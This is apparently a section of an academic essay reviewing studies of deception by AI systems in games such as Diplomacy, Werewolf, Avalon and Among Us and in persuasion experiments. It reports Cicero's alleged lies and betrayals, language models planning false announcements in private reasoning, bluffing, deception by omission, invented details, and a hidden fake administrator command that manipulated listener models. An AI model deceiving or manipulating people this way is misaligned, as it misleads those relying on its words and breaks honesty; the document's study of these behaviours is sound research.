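Perceived interest may still have influenced Cicero indirectly. If people ignore offers that look self-serving, a model trained on their games could learn that such offers change little, and the value filter would then tend to select other messages. That would meet the behavioural standard for tracking the listener's view without any representation of the speaker's apparent motives. Bakhtin and colleagues report no test of this, but they acknowledge that Cicero evaluated dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not model how its messages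 might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

Alon and colleagues cite Cicero as a system that came to hide information without an explicit model of its opponent. That description fits how Cicero handled motives, but it is too strong for the system as a whole, because Cicero predicted every opponent's orders.

Cicero did well without such a model. Between August and October 2022 it played 40 games in an online league, with five minutes for each round of talks, and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, more than twice the 12.4% average of its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The researchers did not tell players in those games that they were facing an AI. In an earlier experiment without dialogue, some players had tried to identify the AI so that they could attack it.

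### Three disputed exchanges

Park and colleagues found behaviour in the game transcripts that they considered plainly dishonest. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was reassured, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack and that England thought it had French support. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception.

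Mike Lewis, one of the developers, had written that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" but sometimes changed its mind. On this account, Cicero's message to England matched its plan at the time, and the plan changed later. Park and colleagues reply that a change of mind cannot explain the exchange, because Cicero approached England only after it had planned the attack with Germany. Their objection is strong, because for Lewis's account to be true, Cicero would have had to switch to England's side and then back to Germany's.

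The way Cicero ran in the league makes an innocent explanation somewhat more plausible. To answer quickly, it used a separate machine for each conversation. Each machine recomputed its plan only when its own partner wrote, and it could reuse an old plan for several messages. The machine writing to England might therefore have used a plan that did not reflect the latest exchange with Germany.

An intent was also just a list of orders, so it could not include the part of the promise to England about what Cicero would do if someone else invaded. The orders for later turns came from a model that imitated human players, not from the planner. A promise about next year could therefore match its intent even if Cicero had made no strategic decision to keep it.

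Whether Cicero lied to England depends on the plan behind that message, which the transcript does not include. The case that Cicero deceived England is stronger, because England had a false belief about French support and Cicero left it uncorrected. If the language model had drafted a warning to England, the value filter would probably have discarded it, because England would have used the warning to defend itself. A system that selects messages in this way keeps its victims uninformed because doing so benefits it. That comes close to meeting Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition of intention, and so to deception by omission.

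The second kind of case is betrayal. Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. In another game, as Austria, it attacked Russia despite their non-aggression agreement. The developers' reply fits these cases better, because making a sincere promise can give an agent a reason to break it later.

Suppose Cicero expects a score of 0.20 if it leaves England alone. If it attacks, it expects 0.30 if the English fleet has left and 0.15 if the fleet is still there. At first it thinks the fleet has a 20% chance of leaving, which makes attacking worth 0.18 on average, so Cicero plans to keep the peace and truthfully tells England so. England believes it, and Cicero now thinks the fleet has an 80% chance of leaving. Attacking is now worth 0.27 on average, so Cicero changes its plan.

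Cicero's preference for staying consistent with the conversation was too weak to prevent this. The planner added 0.003 times the logarithm of an order's probability under the human model to that order's score. If that model assigned a 90% chance to keeping the peace and 5% to attacking, this term would lower the score for attacking, relative to keeping the peace, by only 0.003 × ln(0.90/0.05), or about 0.009. The attack in the example gains 0.07, about eight times as much.

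Cicero never lies in this example, but England is as badly off as if Cicero had lied. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the promise was not self-committing, because Cicero lost its incentive to keep it once England believed it. If Cicero then stays silent to protect its attack, it deceives England by omission. England needs to know both whether Cicero is sincere and how long its plans will last.

When the Russian player asked why it had attacked, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to "stab" it. This might have been true, since the planner predicted Russia's moves. But the developers acknowledge that they had little control over how Cicero explained its actions. The language model could produce a reason that a human player might give, whether or not it was the planner's reason, so the answer looks more like indifference to truth than a lie.

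In the third case, Cicero's computers went down for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, Cicero said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have won Cicero some trust by making it seem human. The statement was false, but nothing in the planner represented a girlfriend or the reason for the absence, so there is little basis for saying that Cicero believed it was false. Brown and colleagues explain that the language model tended to invent details about its personal life because human players often chat about theirs. The developers blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet", to reduce such errors.

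This excuse is also better explained by indifference to truth than by lying. It could still reinforce the false belief that the player was a person, but the researchers were largely responsible for that belief because they had chosen to maintain it until the experiment was over.

### Fewer broken promises, more suspicion

Transcripts chosen as examples of dishonesty cannot show how often Cicero misled people, or whether misleading them helped it win. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* addresses both questions with 24 games in which two to four people played and Cicero ran the remaining powers. The players knew that at least one opponent was a bot. Before each round of talks, they entered their intended moves. They also labelled each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie.

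A program translated the messages into claims about moves and compared them with the final orders. It recorded a broken commitment if a player agreed to a move but did not make it. It recorded successful persuasion if a player made a move that was not in their original plan and that someone else had suggested. For Cicero, the researchers took the original plan from its logged intents.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
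|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, although it broke fewer commitments than its human opponents and was only about half as successful at persuading people as they were. The persuasion figures are more reliable than those for broken commitments, because only about half of the cases flagged by the program used to detect broken commitments were genuine. That program also missed betrayals that did not involve a specific move, such as a false promise of an alliance. It counted honest changes of plan as broken commitments, so its figures do not measure lying.

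People nevertheless suspected Cicero more than they suspected one another, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. This fits premise 2, since suspicion did not follow the speaker's record of broken commitments. It is weaker evidence than the experiment with warnings about ChatGPT, because nobody varied Cicero's apparent motives while holding its messages constant. People may also have mistaken some of Cicero's errors for deceit. In one of Meta's test games, Cicero asked Italy to move an army to Venice and later objected to the move.

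The human players also lied to Cicero more often than to each other. They labelled 5.3% of their messages to Cicero as lies (273 of 5,151), compared with 2.0% of their messages to other people (45 of 2,276). They may have thought a bot would not hold a grudge.

*It Takes Two to Lie*, by Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, presents a larger record of human lying, with 17,289 messages from 12 games, some of which lasted a month. Senders had to label each message as truthful or deceptive before it was delivered, and recipients then judged whether it was truthful. The researchers paid a small bonus for the most successful lies, but senders marked fewer than 5% of messages as lies. In the two games set aside for testing, recipients caught only 42 of 207 lies.

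People rarely lied, even though the game is famous for betrayal, and they were usually believed when they did. In one game, the player controlling Italy grew too strong for any single rival and faced an alliance of the other four. Italy told each of them that it would accept a five-way draw, and they believed it despite its earlier deceptions. It then attacked and knocked Austria out of the game. The offer may have worked because settling for a draw seems to go against the interest of a player who could win outright. This is a guess, since Peskov and colleagues did not ask the victims what they thought Italy wanted.

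The human senders' lie rate cannot be compared directly with Cicero's 0.76%, because the humans reported their own intentions and could count a misleading omission or a false claim about another player as a lie. The program that assessed Cicero looked only for moves that did not match its messages. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* offers a fairer comparison because it used the same program to assess both, and it found that people broke commitments more often than Cicero did.

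The researchers also restricted what Cicero could say. In 180 games, seven copies of Cicero played one another, and only three could send messages. Depending on the game, those three wrote freely, sent only messages about moves, or sent random messages from old games. The best setting added an estimated 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. The true effect of the messaging setting could easily have been zero.

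Cicero is a poor opponent for this test, however, because it reacts little to messages. Brown and colleagues found that sending more messages to other copies of Cicero had almost no effect on the outcome. Against agents that simply imitated human players, Cicero did worse when it was silent and better when it sent more messages, although their content seemed to matter little. Neither experiment shows how a silent Cicero would have done against people.

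Lee's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* quotes Jonathan May, one of the researchers, who attributed Cicero's wins to its knowledge of good moves and said that it "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous". May also said that its messages did not reflect what it was doing. In Meta's tests, however, experts judged 93% of its messages consistent with its plan even before filtering. Both observations can be true if Cicero often changed its plan after sending a message.

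Talk does seem to matter when people play one another. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) analysed human games in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* and found that discussing concrete moves was the tactic most closely associated with gaining supply centres (correlation 0.24). Eventual winners also negotiated more than losers throughout the game, even among players with the same number of supply centres. These figures do not prove that talk caused the gains, since players who have willing allies may talk more because things are going well.

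Still, Cicero won a game that invites deception without deceiving people convincingly. Its opponents knew that a bot was playing, distrusted its messages and mostly ignored its suggestions. It beat them through better moves, though an agent that planned less well might have had to lie convincingly to win. An agent's success in a competitive game is therefore poor evidence that it can mislead a wary listener.

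### Language models without special training

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that lets ordinary language models play full games of Diplomacy without extra training. It describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and lets models negotiate. Even models with 24 billion parameters could finish games. The framework has no equivalent of the intents that tied Cicero's messages to its orders.

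To measure reliability, the researchers followed four models through eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises, and another checked whether the model's next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke an average of 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%, with Qwen3 and Mistral Small in between. These rates are not directly comparable with Cicero's much lower rate, which is a share of all messages rather than of promises.

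The models broke between 60% and 78% of their promises to join an attack or support another player's units, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand how much a promise would limit their strategy, and break the ones that would limit it most.

Incompetence could produce much the same pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but keeping a promise of support requires exactly the right order. In the main benchmark, the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The judge was also only moderately consistent across repeated runs on the same messages. The results show that these models' promises are unreliable, but not how many of the promises were lies.

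In a separate experiment, the researchers set up a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey how to win them over. Lies persuaded a listener to soften its view 11% of the time, while appeals to reason, fairness or empathy had little effect. A fake administrator's command hidden in the message worked 31% of the time. All the listeners ran on Mistral Small, so the experiment mainly shows how easily one small model could be manipulated. The researchers also told the model playing Turkey to lie, so it is unclear whether it would have done so on its own.

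In games without messages, OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points on the benchmark. With messages, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with other players made it less likely to take their territory.

More recent models have also bluffed without being told to. *Age of LLM* (2026) reports on a two-player war game in which each side sees only part of the map and messages are cheap talk. Near the end of a game, 28% of the losing side's messages made threats it could not carry out. The best model, GPT-5.5, won through consistent play.

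The models in that game mentioned their attacks 22% of the time and tank production 41% of the time, but silo construction only 14% of the time. They may have been hiding the silo or forgotten to mention it. Their messages don't show which, though a record of their private reasoning might.

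## Whether language models plan lies around how others see them

Researchers increasingly record what language models write in private before they speak or act. These records help answer three questions: whether models break promises when doing so benefits them, whether they plan to break them, and whether they choose what to say based on how the listener sees them. Premise 3 concerns the third question, but the first two also matter because a model that deceives only by accident cannot be planning its lies around how others see it.

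### Promises that models break

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues tested nine models on six well-known games about cooperation. One is Diner's Dilemma, in which, say, five people agree to split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and adds 8 to the bill, while a cheap one gives 5 and adds 2. Each diner ends up with 3 points if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But a diner who switches to the expensive dish gains 5 points of enjoyment and pays only 1.2 more, whatever the others do. Each therefore has a reason to promise to order the cheap dish, hope the others keep the same promise, and then order the expensive one.

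The experimenters told each model the rules, what it had supposedly announced and what the other players had announced, and then asked for its move. On average, the models broke 56.6% of their promises, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Shi and colleagues count every broken promise as a lie, but none meets the traditional definition, because the experimenters chose the announcements and the models never stated anything they believed false.

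Some of the rates are what a model would produce if it ignored its promise. A model that always orders the expensive dish breaks its promise in 50% of scenarios, because the experimenters assign it the cheap announcement half the time. In a game called Public Goods, players announce a contribution of between 0 and 5 tokens, and contributing nothing always pays best. A model that never contributes will contradict five of the six possible announcements, or 83%. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini broke their promises at these rates in both games. They may still have considered the promise and rejected it, since that would produce the same rates.

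Breaking a promise could also help everyone. In one scenario, three fishermen share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. The other two have announced catches of four each and the model has announced two, which would leave everybody with nothing. The model can save the lake by catching one fish instead. When a model could gain by breaking its word without harming the group, it did so 72.9% of the time on average, compared with 38.4% when the gain came at the group's expense. The two kinds of opportunity mostly arose in different games, so the lower rate may not reflect restraint.

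Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 grade the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken promises, looking for signs that the models were aware of breaking them. About half of the explanations did not mention the announcement. Another 30% acknowledged the change in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering". Only 16% described it as something like a lie or a betrayal, or reasoned about it strategically, for instance by noting that nobody could enforce the promise. The models differed greatly in how often they left out the announcement, with GPT-5-mini doing so in 83% of its explanations and Qwen3-235B in 19%.

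Shi and colleagues conclude that models mostly broke promises in unreflective pursuit of a higher payoff. The evidence is fairly weak, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and a model may have noticed the contradiction without mentioning it. The explanations can also suggest more calculation than took place. In a fishing game, the experimenters assigned Claude Sonnet 4.5 an announcement that it would catch no fish. It then caught five and explained that it had announced zero "to encourage others to catch more", inventing a motive for a choice it had not made. The motive also does not make sense, since larger catches by the others would have endangered the lake.

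In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), models managed industry, armies and a shared natural environment, and declared in advance whom they would attack. Some declarations were deceptive even when the instructions did not allow lying. Permission to lie made deception more frequent, mostly in the form of bluffs and diversions rather than direct betrayals.

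### Lies in the private plan

A false declaration might reflect a later change of mind, as Cicero's developers argued about its betrayals. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded models' plans to distinguish such changes from premeditated lies. Three models played the same six games for ten rounds, in groups of five players. In each round, every model first wrote a private plan of what it would do and say. The models then announced their moves one after another, and each chose its real move after seeing all the announcements. The researchers counted a broken announcement as premeditated if it already contradicted the private plan and the model then followed the plan.

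The table shows how often each model broke its announcements when it played against copies of itself.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the player who makes the least effort, so misleading the others is risky. In El Farol Bar, going out is fun only if fewer than half the players go, so each player wants the others to stay home. The differences between games are so large that it makes little sense to call any of these models honest or dishonest in general.

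In the settings where models most often broke their announcements, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in their private plans. In Volunteer's Dilemma, however, where one player must accept a loss or everyone suffers a larger one, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its breaches in advance. It seems to have decided on the rest after hearing the other players.

The premeditated cases are lies in the ordinary sense, since the model wrote down one move and announced a different one to the other players. But the procedure made such lies easy. The prompt included an instruction to maximise the model's outcome and separate questions about what it would do and what it would say, a hint that the answers might differ. The model also saw its plan again before the final choice, which presumably made it more likely to follow the plan. The high rates show that these models readily plan a false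 announcement when given an occasion to, but not how often they would do so otherwise.

A planned lie can also be useless to the liar. In Diner's Dilemma, Llama-4-Maverick broke 98.4% of its announcements by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, which made it look greedier than it was. Its five copies earned an average of 2.99 points each, close to the 3 they would have earned by always ordering the cheap dish. GPT-5.2 lied in the expected way, promising the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, and its copies earned 2 points each. Llama's plans contradicted its announcements about as often as GPT-5.2's did, but a player thinking about how it looked to the other diners would not have chosen Llama's lie.

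Repeated rounds better show whether models respond to their reputation. After each round, the players saw who had kept their word and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. In Diner's Dilemma, copies of GPT-5.2 kept making the same false promise for all ten rounds, although their trust in one another stayed between about 1.0 and 1.2. This suggests they weren't considering whether the others still believed the promise.

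Claude Opus 4.6 looks more responsive. It broke every announcement in the first round of Diner's Dilemma but only 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. Trust among its copies rose from 1.00 to 2.92. It may have adjusted to being caught, but the copies may equally have imitated one another or dropped a lie that gained them nothing. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both began by falsely promising cheap orders about 90% of the time, and by the fourth round both truthfully announced expensive ones. Trust rose from about 1.3 to 4.0. Every player earned exactly 2 points per round throughout, so neither lying nor honesty affected their scores.

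Some listeners were so trusting that a speaker didn't need to consider its reputation. Llama ordered cheaply when the others announced cheap orders, even after they had repeatedly broken their word. A single Llama among four Claudes averaged 0.02 points a round, while each Claude averaged 2.62. Llama did slightly worse when it announced last, because it had heard more false promises to act on.

### Misleading a burglar who expects a trick

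Unlike these games, an older set of experiments required the speaker to think about how the listener saw it. In *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff (2023) wrote short scenarios in which a burglar asks which of two rooms contains a valuable object, and the model, whose goal is to protect the object, must point to one. In the simple version, the model should point to the wrong room. In the harder version, a friend has told the model that the burglar knows it plans to trick him. A burglar who expects a lie will go to the other room, so the model must point to the right room to mislead him. The second set of scenarios used the same logic with labels on boxes.

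The results for GPT-4, the strongest of the ten models tested, were as follows.

| Task | Rooms | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predict where someone warned of a trick will look | 95.4% | 98.8% |
| Mislead an unsuspecting burglar | 98.3% | 100% |
| Mislead a burglar who expects a trick | 11.7% | 62.1% |
| The same, after reasoning step by step | 70.0% | 72.9% |

GPT-4 could predict almost perfectly what a forewarned person would do, but it rarely used this ability when choosing a lie. It misled the forewarned burglar only 11.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing, apparently because it told the ordinary lie that works on someone who suspects nothing. Hagendorff attributes this to the models often losing track of which object was where once they had to take the burglar's suspicions into account. An instruction to think through everyone's intentions, beliefs and knowledge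 removed much of the problem.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models commonly reason at length before they answer, so its failure without such reasoning is weak evidence about what they can do. Even a perfect score would leave part of premise 3 untested. The scenario included what the burglar believed about the model, whereas a liar must usually work that out. The scoring also depended on the assumption that a burglar trusts the householder unless someone warns him. A wary burglar would distrust the householder without a warning, because he can see that the householder stands to gain from misdirecting him.

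### Considering how a speech will sound

In *Avalon*, players have to infer how others see them from the conversation. *Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives models a procedure for doing this. A model first guesses every player's role from the game so far, writes down its private thoughts, and drafts a speech. It then answers a question along the lines of how the other roles, both Good and Evil, would perceive the speech. Finally, it revises its thoughts and the speech, and the other players hear only the revised speech. Because players' interests follow from their roles, asking how others will perceive a speech is close to asking what interest it will reveal.

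The player in the role of Merlin knows which players are Evil, but Good loses the game if Evil works out who Merlin is. Without the procedure, a model playing Merlin objected to a proposed team by announcing that it was Merlin and knew the team included an Evil player. With the procedure, the model voiced doubts about the suspicious players but did not reveal the source of its knowledge.

Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered. The full version had the highest success rate in every setting, with ChatGPT and Claude playing Good and with ChatGPT playing Evil. Removing the question about how others would perceive the speech lowered the success rate, but this question and the guesses about other players' roles made the most difference for the Good side. For Evil players, who have to lie most, revising the draft mattered more. They may have gained more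 from catching careless slips than from considering how others saw them.

Evil won 85.0% of games when neither side used the procedure and 70.6% when both did, so the procedure did not favour liars overall. Good's share rose only from 15.0% to 19.4%, which leaves a tenth of the games in which both sides used it unaccounted for, so the size of the benefit to Good is uncertain. The procedure seems to have helped Good players detect lies more than it helped Evil players conceal them.

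This is the most direct evidence that considering the listener's view makes a model's speech more effective. Wang and colleagues prompted the models to do this, so the results don't show whether models do it unprompted. The models also dated from 2023, and a model whose reasoning already covers how its words will sound would gain less from the prompt.

### What an accusation does for the accuser

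Whether a liar needs to know how its listeners see it depends on how they react. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, measured these reactions in the game Werewolf. They collected 1,224 messages from 200 games between models. Each message accused a player of being a werewolf or cast suspicion on them. Forty versions of openly available models then took the place of a villager who heard the message. Before reading it, each model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (certainly a villager) to +3 (certainly a werewolf). Afterwards, it reported how much its view of each had changed.

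On average, direct accusations by werewolves raised suspicion of the accused by 0.74 points and lowered suspicion of the werewolf by 0.34. But the effect varied with how the listener already saw the accuser, especially in the larger models. The table shows average changes in suspicion after messages from werewolves, in models with up to 4 billion parameters and in those with at least 30 billion. A positive number means more suspicion.

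| Accuser's standing beforehand | Accused, small models | Accuser, small models | Accused, large models | Accuser, large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.72 | −0.58 | 1.00 | −0.43 |
| Neutral | 0.50 | −0.48 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| Distrusted | 0.30 | −0.56 | −0.12 | 0.47 |

A werewolf facing small models benefits from accusing someone, whatever its own reputation. But if a werewolf facing large models is already under suspicion, accusing someone makes the listeners suspect it more and the player it accused slightly less.

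This supports premise 1 for artificial listeners. A villager who distrusts the accuser thinks the accuser is on the other side and has a reason to lie, and the larger models discounted the accusation accordingly. They went further than the Bayesian listener in the Diplomacy example, who at worst ignores an opponent's claim. They reacted more like people who take a weak argument from a motivated speaker as evidence against its conclusion.

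A liar who plays against such listeners therefore benefits from knowing how they see it. An accusation works well for a trusted werewolf, but a distrusted one would do better with almost anything else. Large models, however, believed a trusted werewolf about as readily as a trusted villager, raising their suspicion of the accused by 1.00 for the werewolf and 0.96 for the villager. Yang and colleagues showed each model its earlier rating before asking for the change, which may have influenced the answers. They also studied only listeners, so they do not know whether the werewolves considered their own standing when choosing accusations.

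### Vague impostors

Milkowski and Weninger (2026) provide evidence about speakers in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*. They ran 1,100 games of Among Us, each with four to eight copies of the model Llama 3.2 as players, and used Google's Gemini to sort the deceptive remarks into types. Of these remarks, 91.2% were vague or noncommittal, such as a player saying that they were near the storage room but did not really see what happened. Only 2.2% were outright falsehoods, such as a false alibi, and 0.7% left out relevant facts. Gemini could not interpret the rest.

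Deception was more common in games where players ejected more people (correlation 0.56 for vague remarks). Milkowski and Weninger suggest that impostors respond to growing suspicion by becoming more evasive. If so, they are adapting to how others see them, as premise 3 predicts. A speaker under suspicion would also have reason to be vague, because listeners can check a specific alibi against what they saw.

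Vague remarks may increase with ejections simply because games with more ejections have more meetings, which give every player more chances to say something vague. Vague remarks also increased along with the players' ordinary requests and suggestions, as one would expect if players were simply talking more. They were the most common type among impostors and also among crewmates, who have no murders to hide, so much of the evasiveness may just be how Llama 3.2 talks. To show that impostors adapt to suspicion, the researchers would have to compare the same impostor in the same position when other players suspect it and when they don't.

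Another problem is that the categories come from a theory of how people deceive one another. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of models playing Werewolf in Chinese, draws on similar research and cautions that it does not validate the resulting measures for language models. Even the two people who labelled a sample of the Among Us remarks agreed only 73% of the time.

The vagueness did not help impostors win, whatever caused it, and no type of deception predicted the outcome of a game. The number of impostors and whether the crew ejected anyone mattered much more. The amount of discussion made almost no difference.

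### How convincing the lies are

Earlier hidden-role experiments do not suggest that models were especially persuasive liars either. In *Hoodwinked* (2023), players search a house for the key to get out while one of them secretly murders the others. After a murder, the surviving players vote on whom to banish. They banished the killer in 55% of games with discussion before the vote and 33% of games without it. Discussion helped the honest players more than the killer, even though the killer could use it to lie.

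*WOLF* (2025) measures lying in games of Werewolf by having the speaker and the other players label each statement. According to Joshi's summary in *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), werewolves spoke deceptively on 31% of their turns. When other players called a statement deceptive, they were right 71% to 73% of the time, but their overall accuracy was only about 52%. The speakers' own labels were treated as the truth, so a werewolf that mislabelled its lies would distort these figures.

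A model's success at fooling other models is a poor guide to how well it would fool people. Llama-4-Maverick kept believing diners who had broken their word round after round, and the smallest models in Werewolf raised their opinion of an accuser they had just rated as a probable werewolf. People can be credulous too, but in the experiments on advice they paid attention to what the adviser stood to gain. A lie that works on a credulous model may fail on a person who considers the speaker's interests. A lie could also fool a person but not a model that has a better record of what the speaker said earlier.

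The games also permit lying, and an impostor that admitted its role would be playing badly. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 refused direct requests to write deceptive content but used the same deceptive logic when it played an Evil character in Avalon. These experiments are therefore better evidence of what models can do than of what they are inclined to do when nobody has assigned them a side. It is also often unclear in hidden-role tests what the speaker gained from a particular lie. Shi and colleagues make this point about LieCraft, a 2026 test of deception that uses long hidden-role games without explicit payoffs. Without payoffs, it is hard to tell a lie that served the speaker from one that merely suited the role.

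### Stated beliefs and actual choices

A model's private reasoning would establish what it thinks about its listeners only if the reasoning were accurate and the model acted on it. Joshi tested the accuracy of models' beliefs about a hidden fact in a chess variant where each player can secretly transfer the king's status to another piece. Capturing the piece that holds this status wins the game. On every turn, the model chose a move and stated how likely each of several opposing pieces was to hold the status.

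Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures in which it put the chance that the captured piece was royal above one half, but only one of those pieces was royal. Four other model set-ups were also overconfident, though less so, and the samples were too small to rank them reliably. A model could win despite such mistakes, so counting wins and losses would not have revealed them.

This is an extreme case, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had already ranked last of 15 models on another benchmark at judging its own certainty. The opponent was also a simple program that did not talk. But a liar who plans around the listener's suspicions has to estimate them, and they are just as hidden as the royal piece. If a model can be so confident and wrong about where a piece is, its written claim that "they trust me" may be no more reliable.

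Models may also ignore beliefs that would help them. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, built a program that tracked each player's likely role in nine-player games of Werewolf and, in some games, gave the players these estimates. Across 200 matched pairs of games, the village won 20.5% of games without the estimates and 39.0% with them. Yet the players' actions agreed with the estimates only about 21% of the time.

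The village benefited more when only the werewolves received the estimates than when only the villagers did. This is hard to explain if players used the information as intended, because a werewolf with a better idea of who holds which role should be more dangerous. Some disagreement between beliefs and actions is reasonable, since a werewolf may vote against its own judgement to look like a villager. Gao and colleagues have not determined on a large scale which disagreements are mistakes and which are deliberate strategy, and they leave the cause of the improvement open.

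A model might therefore write a sensible account of how the village sees it and then ignore that account when it speaks. It might also adjust its speech to the village's suspicions without writing about them, as a program that learns to bluff by trial and error can. Shi and colleagues propose supplementing written reasoning with probes of the model's internal activity, which might detect considerations that the written reasoning omits. None of these experiments tested whether a speaker changes its story when only its perceived interest changes.

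## Persuasion that succeeds without modelling the listener

The players in these games knew that someone might be lying to them. Listeners outside such games are often less suspicious, and a speaker may be able to change their minds without finding out what they think. If so, many liars never face the problem that premise 3 describes.

### Choosing which facts to reveal

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. In a version about AI policy, each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three outcomes.

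Suppose the target likes all three, and scores a proposal by adding a point for every increase it knows about and subtracting one for every decrease. At first, proposal C scores 1, and A and B score 0. The persuader wants A. It can win by revealing that A speeds up development, which raises A's score to 1, and that C weakens safety, which lowers C's score to 0. But B speeds up development too, and also increases trust. If the persuader reveals those facts as well, B scores 2 and the target chooses it. The persuader must therefore reveal some truths and withhold others, which can amount to deception by omission, since the target is left thinking that A suits it best.

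In the "revealed" condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the "hidden" condition, it has to ask or guess.

The first target was a simple program, or bot. It answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and chose whichever proposal scored best on the facts it had, keeping its earlier choice if there was a tie. Eloquence had no effect on it. A persuader who picked facts at random would need to hit both useful ones and miss the two damaging ones. After *n* random picks from the nine facts, with repeats allowed, the chance of this is

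(7/9)<sup>*n*</sup> × (1 − 2(6/7)<sup>*n*</sup> + (5/7)<sup>*n*</sup>).

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the damaging facts, and the second is the chance of picking both useful facts from the other seven. The product peaks at 7.5%, with six picks.

In a second experiment, people replaced the bot as the target. They were given a set of values and earned a bonus if they chose the best proposal by those values. In a third, they acted on their own values, which Moore and colleagues estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal when the persuader was OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and when it was a person.

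| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 | Human persuaders | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% | Yes |
| Bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% | Yes |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% | No |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% | Yes |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% | No |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% | Borderline |

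The 94% comes from only 18 games. The difference in that row is significant on its own (p = 0.013) but just misses the usual threshold after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). Moore and colleagues also discarded more than half of the games in the third experiment because the target's first choice did not match the values in the survey. When they put those games back, o3 did significantly better than the human persuaders in both conditions.

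Against the bot with hidden values, o3 did no better than chance. It revealed an average of 5.3 facts per game when two would have been enough, often including the facts that favoured the wrong proposal. Human persuaders asked more questions (6.1 per game, compared with 4.7 for o3) and revealed only 2.5 facts.

With people, o3 asked even fewer questions. In the hidden condition of the second experiment, it asked the target only 0.4 questions per game and revealed 4.4 facts, yet it won half the games. Moore and colleagues calculated that the bot would have accepted o3's proposal after only 2% of the same conversations. Human persuaders won over 34% of their real targets, but their conversations would also have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. People, too, mostly persuaded one another in ways that depended little on working out which facts the target lacked.

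### Why people were easier to move than the bot

In the second experiment, the targets never made a worse choice than the bot would have made from the same conversation, and 19% of the time they made a better one, so they were not simply careless. Some games contained a proposal that suited both players better than the target's first choice, so a persuader could win without harming anyone. People also volunteered what they cared about, so the persuader didn't have to ask. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its first choice, whereas people may have noticed what the persuader wanted and gone along with it, in which case the persuader's apparent interest would have helped it.

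o3 could also make things up. The game specified only the direction of each effect, but in one published conversation about ocean energy, o3 told the target that its preferred plan would spend 2% of revenue on restoring kelp and coral. The target asked several questions about harm to the sea and then chose the plan. Nothing shows that o3 believed the figure was false, so indifference to truth describes it better than lying. Moore and colleagues include the conversation as an illustration and do not report how often o3 invented details.

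Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 persuades by associating familiar arguments with a topic, and they see no sign that it plans around what the listener thinks. They concede that its failure with the bot could have other causes, such as difficulty planning over several steps or dealing with a partner that gives so little feedback. An earlier version of the experiment, reported in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), found the same weakness in o1-preview, o3's predecessor. Models released since o3, which dates from April 2025, may well do better.

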